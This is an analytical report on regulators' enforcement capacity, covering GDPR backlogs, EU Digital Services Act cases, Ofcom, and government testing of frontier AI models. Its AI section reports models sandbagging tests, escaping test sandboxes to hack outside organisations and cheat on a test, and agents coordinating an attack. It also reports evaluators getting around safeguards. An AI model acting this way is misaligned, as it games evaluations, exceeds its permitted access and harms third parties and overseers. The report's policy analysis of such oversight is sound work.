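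The decision counts are rough because Ryan took them from the EDPB's public register, which probably omits many cases. They total fewer than 400 across all countries, even with Ireland's amicable resolutions included, while the Commission reports 990 final decisions by November 2023. A single extra year is unlikely to explain that difference. The omissions may also affect some countries more than others, and Brave warns that the caseload figures are undercounts too. The comparison is good enough to rule out a simple link between budgets and results, but not to measure how much an extra investigator achieves.

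Ryan compared Ireland's 2022 budget with decisions completed by early 2023, but someone hired in 2022 could have contributed little to those decisions. Results improved later, as one would expect if a shortage had been holding enforcement back. Ireland concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, and its total fines have grown by more than half since the Commission's report. The large inquiries remained slow, however. The inquiry into Google took more than six years, even though the authority's staff grew by 79% during that time.

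Where technical specialists worked may have mattered more than how many there were. In 2020 Spain had 36 specialists for 41 lead cases, or about one case per specialist, while Ireland had six per specialist and Luxembourg more than 14. The GDPR lets authorities investigate together, which could have brought Spanish specialists into Irish cases. But by November 2023 authorities had begun only five joint operations, which they blamed on differences in national procedure and unclear rules. Europe had few technical specialists, and the lead-authority system kept most of them from working on cases involving the largest companies.

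Limited capacity best explains the backlog of ordinary complaints, the lack of self-initiated investigations and part of the delay in large cases. Caution better explains the Irish authority's lenient draft decisions. Slow procedure explains why spare capacity was not moved elsewhere and why nearly all of the money from fines is held up in court. The effect of political pressure is harder to assess. Ryan notes that the Irish government resisted an independent review of the authority, but it had also increased the authority's budget faster than most governments had increased theirs.

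### What the new procedural rules change

EU legislators have mainly treated slow cases as a procedural problem. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* also attributes them chiefly to differing national procedures, long timelines and limited transparency. The European Parliament and Council responded with a regulation, *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) says it applies from April 2, 2027, and Mondaq explains that it covers only enforcement actions opened after that date.

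The regulation sets common conditions for accepting a complaint, and the lead authority must respect the first authority's finding that a complaint is admissible. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft decision and can extend this by up to 12 months in complex cases. The first drafts under the ordinary limit should therefore be due around the middle of 2028.

Some of the changes would save work. An authority can close a case through early resolution, with a short draft decision, if the company has already ended the breach and the complainant does not object in time. For straightforward cases, the lead authority can use a simple cooperation procedure with fewer steps. This procedure is not meant for cases that raise new legal questions or affect many people in several countries, so most cases against large platforms will not qualify.

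In the difficult cases, the lead authority must share information and seek agreement with the others much earlier. That could prevent disputes, which take up a lot of staff time at every authority involved. But the other authorities also need staff who can respond, and small ones already struggle to take part. In 2023 Ireland assigned the equivalent of 16 full-time staff to the EDPB's activities, as many people as Estonia's whole authority employed in 2022.

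A step taken after its time limit is still valid, and so is the final decision. This protects the complainant, because otherwise a company could escape a fine whenever its regulator ran late, but it also means that an authority faces little consequence for missing a deadline.

When a lead authority extends its deadline, the one real consequence is that other authorities can declare that people's rights need urgent protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the case is urgent, which makes it easier for the others to take provisional measures in their own countries. An authority can use this option only if it has the staff to prepare such measures, possibly against a company it has never investigated.

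An authority without enough investigators can meet deadlines by working more efficiently, as Denmark's did, or by taking people off other tasks. According to FRA's interviews, the duty to answer every complaint has already displaced investigations that no law required. A deadline for cross-border cases could similarly displace work that still has no deadline. An authority might also meet the deadline by investigating less thoroughly, which would make its decision easier for the company to overturn in court.

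Deadlines could still help indirectly by making shortages visible. At present an outsider cannot tell whether a case that has run for six years is late. From 2028 an authority will be able to show its finance ministry the deadlines it has missed, and the European Commission could cite them against a government that has not provided adequate resources. The Commission has previously brought legal proceedings against Belgium over the independence of its data protection authority. It is uncertain whether it would do the same over staffing, since the GDPR does not define "adequate".

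## How capacity shaped the enforcement of platform rules

The European Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, more than two years after the law began to apply to the largest platforms, and two larger fines within the next eight months. Its team's working time had grown by about 70% between 2024 and 2025. The extra staff probably helped the Commission to advance cases that depend on analysing platforms' systems, but legal procedure, politics and the choice of easier cases also affected the timing.

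### The record from 2023 to 2026

The Commission opened its first DSA case in December 2023, against X. Euronews (2025) reported nine more in 2024, for a total of ten by the end of that year. The European Commission counts 19 by the end of 2025 but says it opened only four that year, which implies 15 at the end of 2024. The two series therefore count cases differently, perhaps because the Commission counts a case again when it splits or extends it. Comparing ten with 19 would overstate the growth in 2025. Jóźwiak (2025), in *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment*, counted 14 cases in November 2025, which fits the lower series.

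| Step | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | No total | About 100 | More than 80 | No total |
| Proceedings opened | 1 | 9 | 4 | At least 3 |
| Preliminary findings | 0 | 1 | 7 | At least 9 |
| Commitments made binding | 0 | 1 | 2 | At least 1 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 2026 figure for preliminary findings counts four pornography platforms separately. The 2025 figure for commitments includes TikTok's promises on advertising transparency, which the Commission accepted on the day it fined X. The Commission mentions only AliExpress's commitments in its annual account.

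The Commission opened a case on January 26, 2026 about Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, which users had asked to make sexualised images of real people. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, cases against the shopping platform Shein and against Snapchat followed in February and March. The Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok for addictive design (February 6), against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos for failing to keep children out (March 26), and against Meta over users under 13 (April 29). Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* covers further preliminary findings against Meta from July.

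The Commission fined Temu €200 million on May 28, 2026 and AliExpress €550 million on July 20, both over illegal goods. The AliExpress fine was the third under the DSA, according to The Straits Times' *AliExpress hit with $812 million fine from EU* (2026), and the Commission does not appear to have imposed another since. The three fines total €870 million.

In the autumn the Commission issued more findings but no known fine. On October 26 it accepted Temu's plan to fix its breach (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). In November it told TikTok to change its video feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Temu received a second set of preliminary findings on November 17, about weak product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers (European Commission's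 *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). On November 30 the Commission made commitments from Meta binding, and three days later it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements.

### The case against X, step by step

In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Commission sent X a request for information about illegal content on the platform. Reviewing X's reply and reports was mainly document work, and the Commission opened formal proceedings about two months later, on December 18.

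The Commission issued preliminary findings on July 12, 2024, after seven months. It found that anyone could buy X's blue checkmark, although users might take it as proof of identity, that X's public archive of advertisements was hard to search, and that X kept researchers from data that the DSA entitles them to. These were the easier parts of the case. The Commission had studied internal documents and interviewed experts, but an outsider could check much of what it found by buying a checkmark or trying to use the archive.

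Illegal content and the spread of disinformation were harder to investigate because doing so requires knowing how X ranks posts. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents on its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, and to preserve records of future changes. A year later it widened this part of the investigation.

The Commission took another 17 months after its preliminary findings to decide the three easier points. It fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, almost two years after opening the case. The technical work on these points should have been mostly complete by the time of the preliminary findings. What remained was access to the file, X's written defence and legal drafting, and the Commission's lawyers had no earlier DSA decision to copy.

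The Commission's work continued after the fine. X had to propose remedies, and the Commission approved its plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, so some of the lawyers who wrote it will probably have to help defend it.

### The case against AliExpress

The case against AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, followed a different timeline. The European Commission's list of enforcement steps begins with requests for information on November 6, 2023 and January 18, 2024. The Commission opened proceedings on March 14, 2024.

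Fifteen months later, on June 18, 2025, the Commission split the case. It accepted commitments on matters such as advertising and recommendations, so it did not have to prove a breach on those matters. The same day, it issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. It imposed the fine for that part 13 months later. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that the fine covered conduct until at least June 2025. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options.

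Loyens & Loeff advised in June 2026 that offering commitments early could help a company avoid a fine, but a month later AliExpress's commitments protected it only on the issues they covered. The commitments also let the regulator's limited team drop those issues and concentrate on one other.

The table sets these two cases beside three others that reached an outcome after preliminary findings.

| Case | Opened | Months to preliminary findings | Months from there to the outcome | Outcome |
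|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | 7 | 17 | €120 million fine |
| TikTok, advertising archive | February 2024 | 15 | 7 | Binding commitments |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | 15 | 13 | €550 million fine |
| Meta, reporting and appeal tools | April 2024 | 18 | 13 | Binding commitments |
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | 9 | 10 | €200 million fine |

### What the technical staff contribute

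The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), the group of specialists in the Commission's research service, opened in April 2023 with its main site in Seville. Its researchers support the DSA team by helping to test algorithms, examine companies' risk assessments and study the long-term effects of recommender systems. They do not decide whether a company has broken the law.

To test the accusation that TikTok's feed has a "rabbit hole effect", for example, researchers could create accounts that pose as users of different ages, have some of them linger on videos about one subject, and record how quickly the feed narrows to that subject. They would need many accounts and repeated runs, since a feed changes from day to day. They would then compare the results with the company's own records, because TikTok could object that artificial accounts behave differently from real people.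 The data scientists in Brussels can write requests that name the right logs and check whether the company has supplied them in full.

Data analysis also matters in cases that have little to do with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were displayed billions of times in the EU. Someone had to produce or check those numbers. The rest of the evidence included Meta's replies to requests for information, outside research, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators.

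The Commission buys much of its expertise. Its nine technical support contracts in 2025, including one on recommender systems, cost €3.54 million. The EU's intellectual property office received €5 million for help with risks such as counterfeiting. Training the Commission's own officers in the technical monitoring of platforms cost only about €40,000. Contractors can fill a gap quickly, but they may be unavailable when a company disputes their measurements two years later.

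The first fines needed relatively little of this expertise. The decision against Temu rests largely on the company's 2024 risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. Lawyers and policy officers can establish that by reading the document. The Commission supported its case with a mystery shopping exercise, in which a high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. It also criticised Temu for not properly assessing whether the platform's design amplified illegal products. Showing that an assessment was inadequate is easier than measuring the amplification.

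The Digital Services Act helps a small team because it requires the company to assess its own risks and makes a poor assessment a breach in itself. The Commission could therefore fine Temu for its risk assessment first and leave the question of whether its safeguards worked until November 2026. This may have been good case management or a way of coping with too few engineers.

### Whether more staff brought faster cases

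Output rose some time after the Commission hired staff, as would be expected if a shortage had been holding cases back. Preliminary findings went from one in 2024 to seven in 2025 and at least nine in 2026. Requests for information fell from about 100 to just over 80, apparently as the team moved from collecting evidence to using it.

A slow period in 2024 also fits the shortage explanation. That July, Euronews (2024) wrote that the Commission might reach preliminary findings against Meta, AliExpress and TikTok by the end of the year, but none came before May 2025. The Commission was well behind with recruitment in 2024, but its political leadership was also changing. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA, resigned in September, and his successor took office in December.

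Speed is harder to judge than output. Some later cases moved quickly, with Temu's reaching preliminary findings in nine months and the four pornography cases in ten. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* dates the opening of those four to May 27, 2025. No other proceedings opened that year, so unfinished cases from 2025 do not distort the comparison. But the pornography sites admitted anyone who declared that they were an adult, which an investigator can confirm in minutes. Because all four companies had the same defect, the team could also reuse its work.

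The older social media cases were much slower. The cases on TikTok's addictive design and Meta's handling of users under 13 each took about two years to reach preliminary findings. The case on Meta's addictive design took 26 months, and the one on scam advertisements took 31. All of them opened in the first half of 2024, when the team was small, and reached preliminary findings only after it had grown.

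The slowest cases were mostly those in which investigators had to understand a recommender system or analyse huge numbers of advertisements. This is the best evidence that technical capacity mattered, because a shortage of lawyers alone would probably have delayed cases of every kind about equally. It isn't proof, since these cases also involve the richest companies and some of the least settled law.

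Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the more recent Grok case as still open on December 3, 2026, more than ten months after it began. She finds that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had been preparing the case since late 2025, before the outcry in January. Still, a team with more time to read the earlier reports might have asked why Grok was missing.

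Staff numbers matter inside the companies too. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. A regulator can penalise the company for having so few safety staff, but it cannot make up for the shortage by hiring more staff of its own.

### Other reasons for the delays

The DSA had no precedents. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, and Jóźwiak considers the provisions on these risks far from clear. She noted in November 2025 that the Commission had issued preliminary findings on risk only against the marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. Detailed EU rules already cover consumer protection, whereas a right such as human dignity requires more judgment. She concluded that the Commission had cautiously started with the easiest targets. The Commission moved on to social media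 risks in February 2026, with TikTok.

Unclear law is a good explanation for the wait over addictive design, which no earlier EU decision had defined. The case on scam advertisements took the longest of all to reach preliminary findings, even though fraud is plainly illegal. A lack of analysts, a low priority or caution towards Meta would explain that delay better than unclear law.

Companies' rights of defence account for a large share of the time a case takes. In the five cases in the table, roughly 30% to 70% of the total time came after preliminary findings. These shares are an upper limit for the effect of procedure, because the Commission spent part of that time on its own drafting, which more lawyers could speed up. The Commission could give companies less time to reply, but a company would then have a stronger argument in court that it could not defend itself properly.

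Pressure from the US government grew during the same years. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X while it negotiated a trade deal with Washington. The Commission fined X less than five months after that report, so that delay can explain only part of the 17 months, unless the Commission had begun to hold back earlier. Jóźwiak also thinks trade talks and the war in Ukraine slowed the Commission.

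The pressure continued after the decision. On September 24, 2026, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in the General Court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission still acted against Meta twice in the following months, but no American company appears to have received a DSA fine since X, and both fines in 2026 went to Chinese marketplaces. Political caution would explain that pattern, but the marketplace cases may also have been easier to prove. A fine for Meta would be strong evidence against the political explanation, while a long period without further action after December's preliminary findings would support it.

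Commissioners also make choices that have nothing to do with Washington, such as which risks to tackle first, and they have clearly favoured child safety. They can also settle cases. The Commission gave Meta four months to simplify its tools for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Reporting something had taken 11 to 20 clicks and should soon take no more than two (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). A fine might have deterred other companies more, but users will get this improvement without waiting for a court.

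A shortage of technical staff seems to have hindered enforcement in the social media cases, while caution and procedure seem to have hindered the final stage of most cases. Hiring more engineers would help with the staff shortage but do little about the caution and procedure.

### The free-speech objection

Some politicians object to a larger team on principle. In *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, Steger and Khan (2025), two members of the European Parliament from right-wing groups, asked the Commission how it would prevent its new staff from influencing public debate. They argued that cooperation with national coordinators increasingly targets criticism of governments by labelling it disinformation, and that extra staff would make this worse. They also wrote that taxpayers pay for the team, but the platforms' fees cover most of its cost.

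The US government makes a similar argument. The day before the fine on X, Vice-President JD Vance accused the EU of preparing to punish the company for refusing to censor. Later that month the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

The Commission answers that the DSA is not a censorship law. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said when she announced the fine that it concerned X's transparency. After the Justice Department stepped in, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that it enforced them objectively.

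The fines so far support the Commission. They concern illegal goods, checkmarks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and none punishes a platform for leaving lawful opinions online. Meta's commitments should even make it easier for users to get wrongly removed posts restored.

The objection is stronger where there is no formal decision. The European Commission says it also holds "regulatory dialogues" with platforms, and its requests for information far outnumber the cases it opens. A company that receives a question about disinformation may remove lawful posts to be safe. Nobody can appeal against a dialogue. More staff could increase this pressure, but they could also finish more cases, with published reasons that a court can check. Publishing the requests and the minutes of the dialogues would address the risk more directly than keeping the team small, since even a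 few officials can send a letter that worries a company.

### Ofcom's larger team and smaller targets

Ofcom opened many more cases than the Commission in 2025, mostly against small services. Its Online Safety Group had 283 people that November. Its power to enforce duties on illegal content began in March, and the child protection duties followed in July. By mid-October it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps. Many were pornography sites without proper age checks. Others were file-sharing services suspected of hosting child abuse images, and the first investigation concerned a suicide forum.

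The fines were small as well. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for ignoring requests for information. In November it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, £55,000. In December it fined AVS Group, a company with 18 pornography sites, a total of £1.05 million. Together these fines come to about 1% of the Commission's fine against X.

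Ofcom was much faster, however, taking between four and six months from opening each of these investigations to issuing the fine, compared with 19 to 28 months for the Commission's three cases. A missing age check is easy to prove, and Ofcom's lawyers spend little time on a company that ignores them. But fines against such companies can also be hard to collect. The American site 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court instead of complying.

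Ofcom, the larger regulator, chose smaller targets than the Commission in 2025, but probably not because of its size. The Commission supervises about two dozen very large services, while the UK's Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services of every size. Ofcom also deals with the biggest platforms through regular supervision, which can change their conduct without producing a case. It also had too little time to complete a complex case that year. A case opened in March 2025 would have ended in October 2026 if it had taken as long as the Commission's fastest fine.

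In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, a large platform, over Grok's sexualised images. The Commission opened its own Grok case two weeks later. Because both cases concern the same product, they allow a fairer comparison of the regulators than their 2025 totals do.

### The national coordinators

The national coordinators started later still. Car (2024), writing for the European Parliament's research service in November, described national enforcement as very limited because governments had been slow to implement the law. The Dutch coordinator, ACM, received its formal designation only in February 2025, almost a year after the deadline. This first delay clearly had a legal cause, because parliament had not yet given investigators their powers. By June 2026 ACM had opened two investigations of its own, into Snapchat and Roblox, and had made no infringement or commitments decisions.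 The Snapchat case had by then become part of the Commission's case. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened three investigations in late 2025, into X, TikTok and LinkedIn, all about how users can report content or complain.

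## How government teams examine frontier AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI models without a legal right to see any of them, which indicates what technical staff can achieve without powers. The Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2, 2026, but in the first four months it mainly sent companies questions. This is early evidence of what legal powers can achieve with a small staff.

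Nobody, not even the developer, has a complete list of what a frontier model can do, so testers at both bodies have to give the model tasks and watch what it does. This difficulty rarely arises with platforms.

### Getting access and choosing risks

AISI has not published how long a typical evaluation takes or how much it costs. The times in this table are rough estimates based on the nature of the work.

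| Step | Main staff | Computing and facilities | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Negotiators, lawyers, security staff | Secure accounts, almost no computing | Days to months |
| Choosing risk areas | Scientists, policy and intelligence officials | Secure rooms for classified information | Mostly before the model arrives |
| Building tests | Engineers, biologists, chemists, security specialists | Practice networks, sometimes a laboratory | Weeks to months for a new test, days to adapt an old one |
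| Running tests | Engineers | Isolated environments and heavy use of the model | Hours to weeks |
| Judging results | Field specialists, statisticians, people who read logs | Secure storage, modest computing | Days to weeks |
| Reporting | Lead researchers, policy officials | Secure channels to the developer and ministers | Days, then months of follow-up |

Before an evaluation starts, the testers and the developer negotiate what access the testers will have and to which version of the model. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers send it requests, so the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) never leave the company. Testers can use a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and the version meant for the public to check whether the safeguards hold. If they get only the public version, they may be unable to tell whether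 the model cannot do something dangerous or is refusing to.

The developer also sets the release date, so any delay in granting access shortens the testing. When AISI and its US counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources. More staff can only partly make up for a short testing period, because some tests cannot start until others have finished.

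That joint evaluation covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The choice of areas matters because a clean result provides no evidence about untested risks. AISI can choose its own areas, but the AI Office has less freedom because the code of practice for general-purpose models already lists four risks that developers must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

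### Building and running the tests

AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, software it wrote and gives away. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring method. The procedure can be a single question, or it can let the model act as an agent that has a command line and a web browser and can keep trying. Inspect sends each task to the model, confines the model's actions to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and logs every step. Because the tasks are separate from the model, a team can run the same test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name, which is one reason a small staff can test many models.

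Building the test tasks is slow. For a cyberattack test, engineers set up an imitation of a company's network, plant weaknesses in it and define what counts as success. They also need to find out whether a person could complete the attack and how long it would take. AISI has a simulated attack with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In biology, specialists write questions that an internet search would not answer, and studies of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory need volunteers, supervision and ethical approval. The best tests also have to stay private, since a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

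A simple calculation shows why computing is often a smaller problem than staff. Suppose a team has 50 tasks, lets the model attempt each one 10 times and allows 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per attempt:

50 × 10 × 5 million = 2.5 billion tokens

Testing a model with 2.5 billion tokens costs $12,500 at an assumed price of $5 per million, roughly a month's salary for a mid-level AISI engineer. The cost rises as models take on longer tasks, and it is much higher if the team has to host a model itself or retrain it for an experiment. AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers for such work.

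Secure facilities have become more important since the summer of 2026. In July, according to Stan, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. A government team that tests models for hacking ability faces the same risk, so it needs engineers who can build an environment with no usable route to the internet and someone on duty who can stop the test.

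### Judging and reporting the results

Small tests give imprecise results. If a model solves half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

If a model scores 50% on a test of 50 tasks, its true success rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a model that scores 60%. Using four times as many tasks would halve the uncertainty, but someone would have to write the extra 150. Repeating the same 50 tasks helps less, because those tasks may be unusually easy or hard.

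For some dangers, though, one success is enough to show that the ability exists. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed the 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. Ten attempts are too few to measure the model's reliability, but they show that it can sometimes complete the attack. AISI also noted that its practice networks lack active defenders, so a success there does not prove the model could break into a well-protected company.

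Failures are harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or a broken tool. It may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Staff read the logs to find out. Reading the 500 logs from the example above at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, more than four weeks of one person's work. Teams use AI to sort the logs, but someone still has to check the sorting.

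The last judgment, whether a risk is acceptable, is not for engineers to make. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, put the lack of agreed harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Without a threshold, AISI can tell ministers that a model is better at hacking than the last one, but it has no rule for when that should delay a release.

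The developer normally gets the results first, so that it can fix problems before release. By December 2025 AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the effort needed had risen from minutes to hours between two models released about six months apart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Fixing them is beneficial, but the developer decides whether to do so.

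Ministers get a broader picture. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in April, in the open letter *AI cyber threats*, that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise. Kendall was then the minister responsible for AISI. The public gets the least detail, partly because a full account of a dangerous ability could help someone use it, and partly because companies share their secrets on condition that they are not made public.

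### The AI Office's first four months

Under the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The office was therefore likely to do little testing in the first few months, whatever the size of its team.

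The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then and that the Office assumed in its requests that companies had used the time to prepare. Developers of the most capable models also had to answer questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

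The containment incidents were the Office's first hard case. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

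Virkkunen may have been describing the August requests, while Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the two incidents to October. The Office probably sent general questions first and specific ones later. According to Stanciuc, the Office wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

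On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. So far the Office's public record consists of requests for information, with no formal case, published evaluation or fine.

This pace does not yet suggest a staff shortage, since the DSA team also took about two months to get from its first request to X to formal proceedings. Checking what the companies say will be harder. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. If the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 people, has to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did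 from logs the developer selected, a shortage of technical staff should start to cause delays. Delays between the companies' replies and any preliminary conclusion would be better evidence of a shortage than the four months that have passed.

### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The larger obstacle may be that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so the Office has no case if that exclusion covers them.

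There are several arguments against applying the exclusion. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report gives a version of this argument, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also covers testing before a model goes on the market, so the case for applying it would be much weaker if customers were already using the model when it escaped. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

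The exclusion also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but in the Act that term refers to a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model that escapes and breaks into another company is not undergoing such a trial, so this is a fairly weak argument against applying the exclusion. Lawyers questioned the extent of the Office's powers in October, and a court may have to settle the matter.

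The question about EU-based victims has a similar purpose. The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union, and Hugging Face is an American company, though French entrepreneurs founded it. Lawyers will decide much of this, but technical staff can help by establishing which model was running, when it went on sale and whose systems it entered.

If the exclusion holds, the remedy would be a clearer law. Legislators could require developers to contain their models during testing and report any escapes, without regulating ordinary research. This small addition might improve oversight of testing more than a large increase in staff would.

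### How AISI lost access to new models

In the autumn of 2026, AISI's staff knew how to test new models, but for some weeks they could not count on getting access to them.

The US government had been taking more control over new models since at least July. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies and public bodies could use the latest models, a decision developers had previously made. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to its GPT-5.6 model. A White House official said the administration did not approve releases.

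In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the House of Commons (described in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

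*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been policy for every new frontier model. When asked why, the official began, "Because they're American companies".

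Anthropic appears to have complied. It offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of US organisations, not to AISI, and said it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. It is less clear whether OpenAI withheld anything, because it declined to comment.

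On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had already withheld a model in early September. The reversal restored permission to share models, but AISI still depends on each developer to do so.

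### What expertise can and cannot do without powers

The episode is unusually good evidence because so little else changed. AISI had the same engineers, budget and software in August, September and October, yet its ability to test new American models before release fell and then recovered with decisions made in Washington. AISI lost some of its access to information but kept the other four parts of regulatory capacity (people, skills, money and tools), so a shortage of those cannot explain the change.

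AISI could still use its expertise to study models already on sale, test open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and work with developers not covered by the White House request. Developers had cooperated with AISI largely because its skill gave them a free and competent test, but this incentive was weaker than a request from the White House.

A White House office asked two companies to wait, apparently without an order behind the request, and at least one did. AISI also asks companies for things that they could refuse. But the US government is an important customer, and Stan notes that earlier in the year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so companies have good reason not to treat its requests as optional. A government that hosts the companies has other sources of leverage besides formal powers.

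This complicates the case for giving AISI statutory powers. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of a power over model access as the second gap. Other gaps include the lack of independent checks of safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop a deployment. The committee makes recommendations on all of them. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, so a developer that wanted British customers would have to cooperate.

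That condition would not have made Anthropic share Mythos 5.1, though, because the company was offering the model only to American organisations and so had no British release to block. The committee itself notes that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A developer facing both a British duty to share and an American instruction to wait might release its model later in Britain, which would delay British companies' access to defensive tools as well as risky ones.

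A statutory power to require access would help more in ordinary conditions. It would stop a company from withdrawing cooperation after an unwelcome finding and let AISI ask for more time or a version of the model without safeguards. But it could also damage AISI's relationship with companies, which now gets it more access than a statute might require. Companies tend to deal with regulators through lawyers, so AISI would need lawyers of its own. The strongest version would keep the research institute separate from the body that uses the power, though the two would then have to share information and staff.

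### AISI's letter and the government's response

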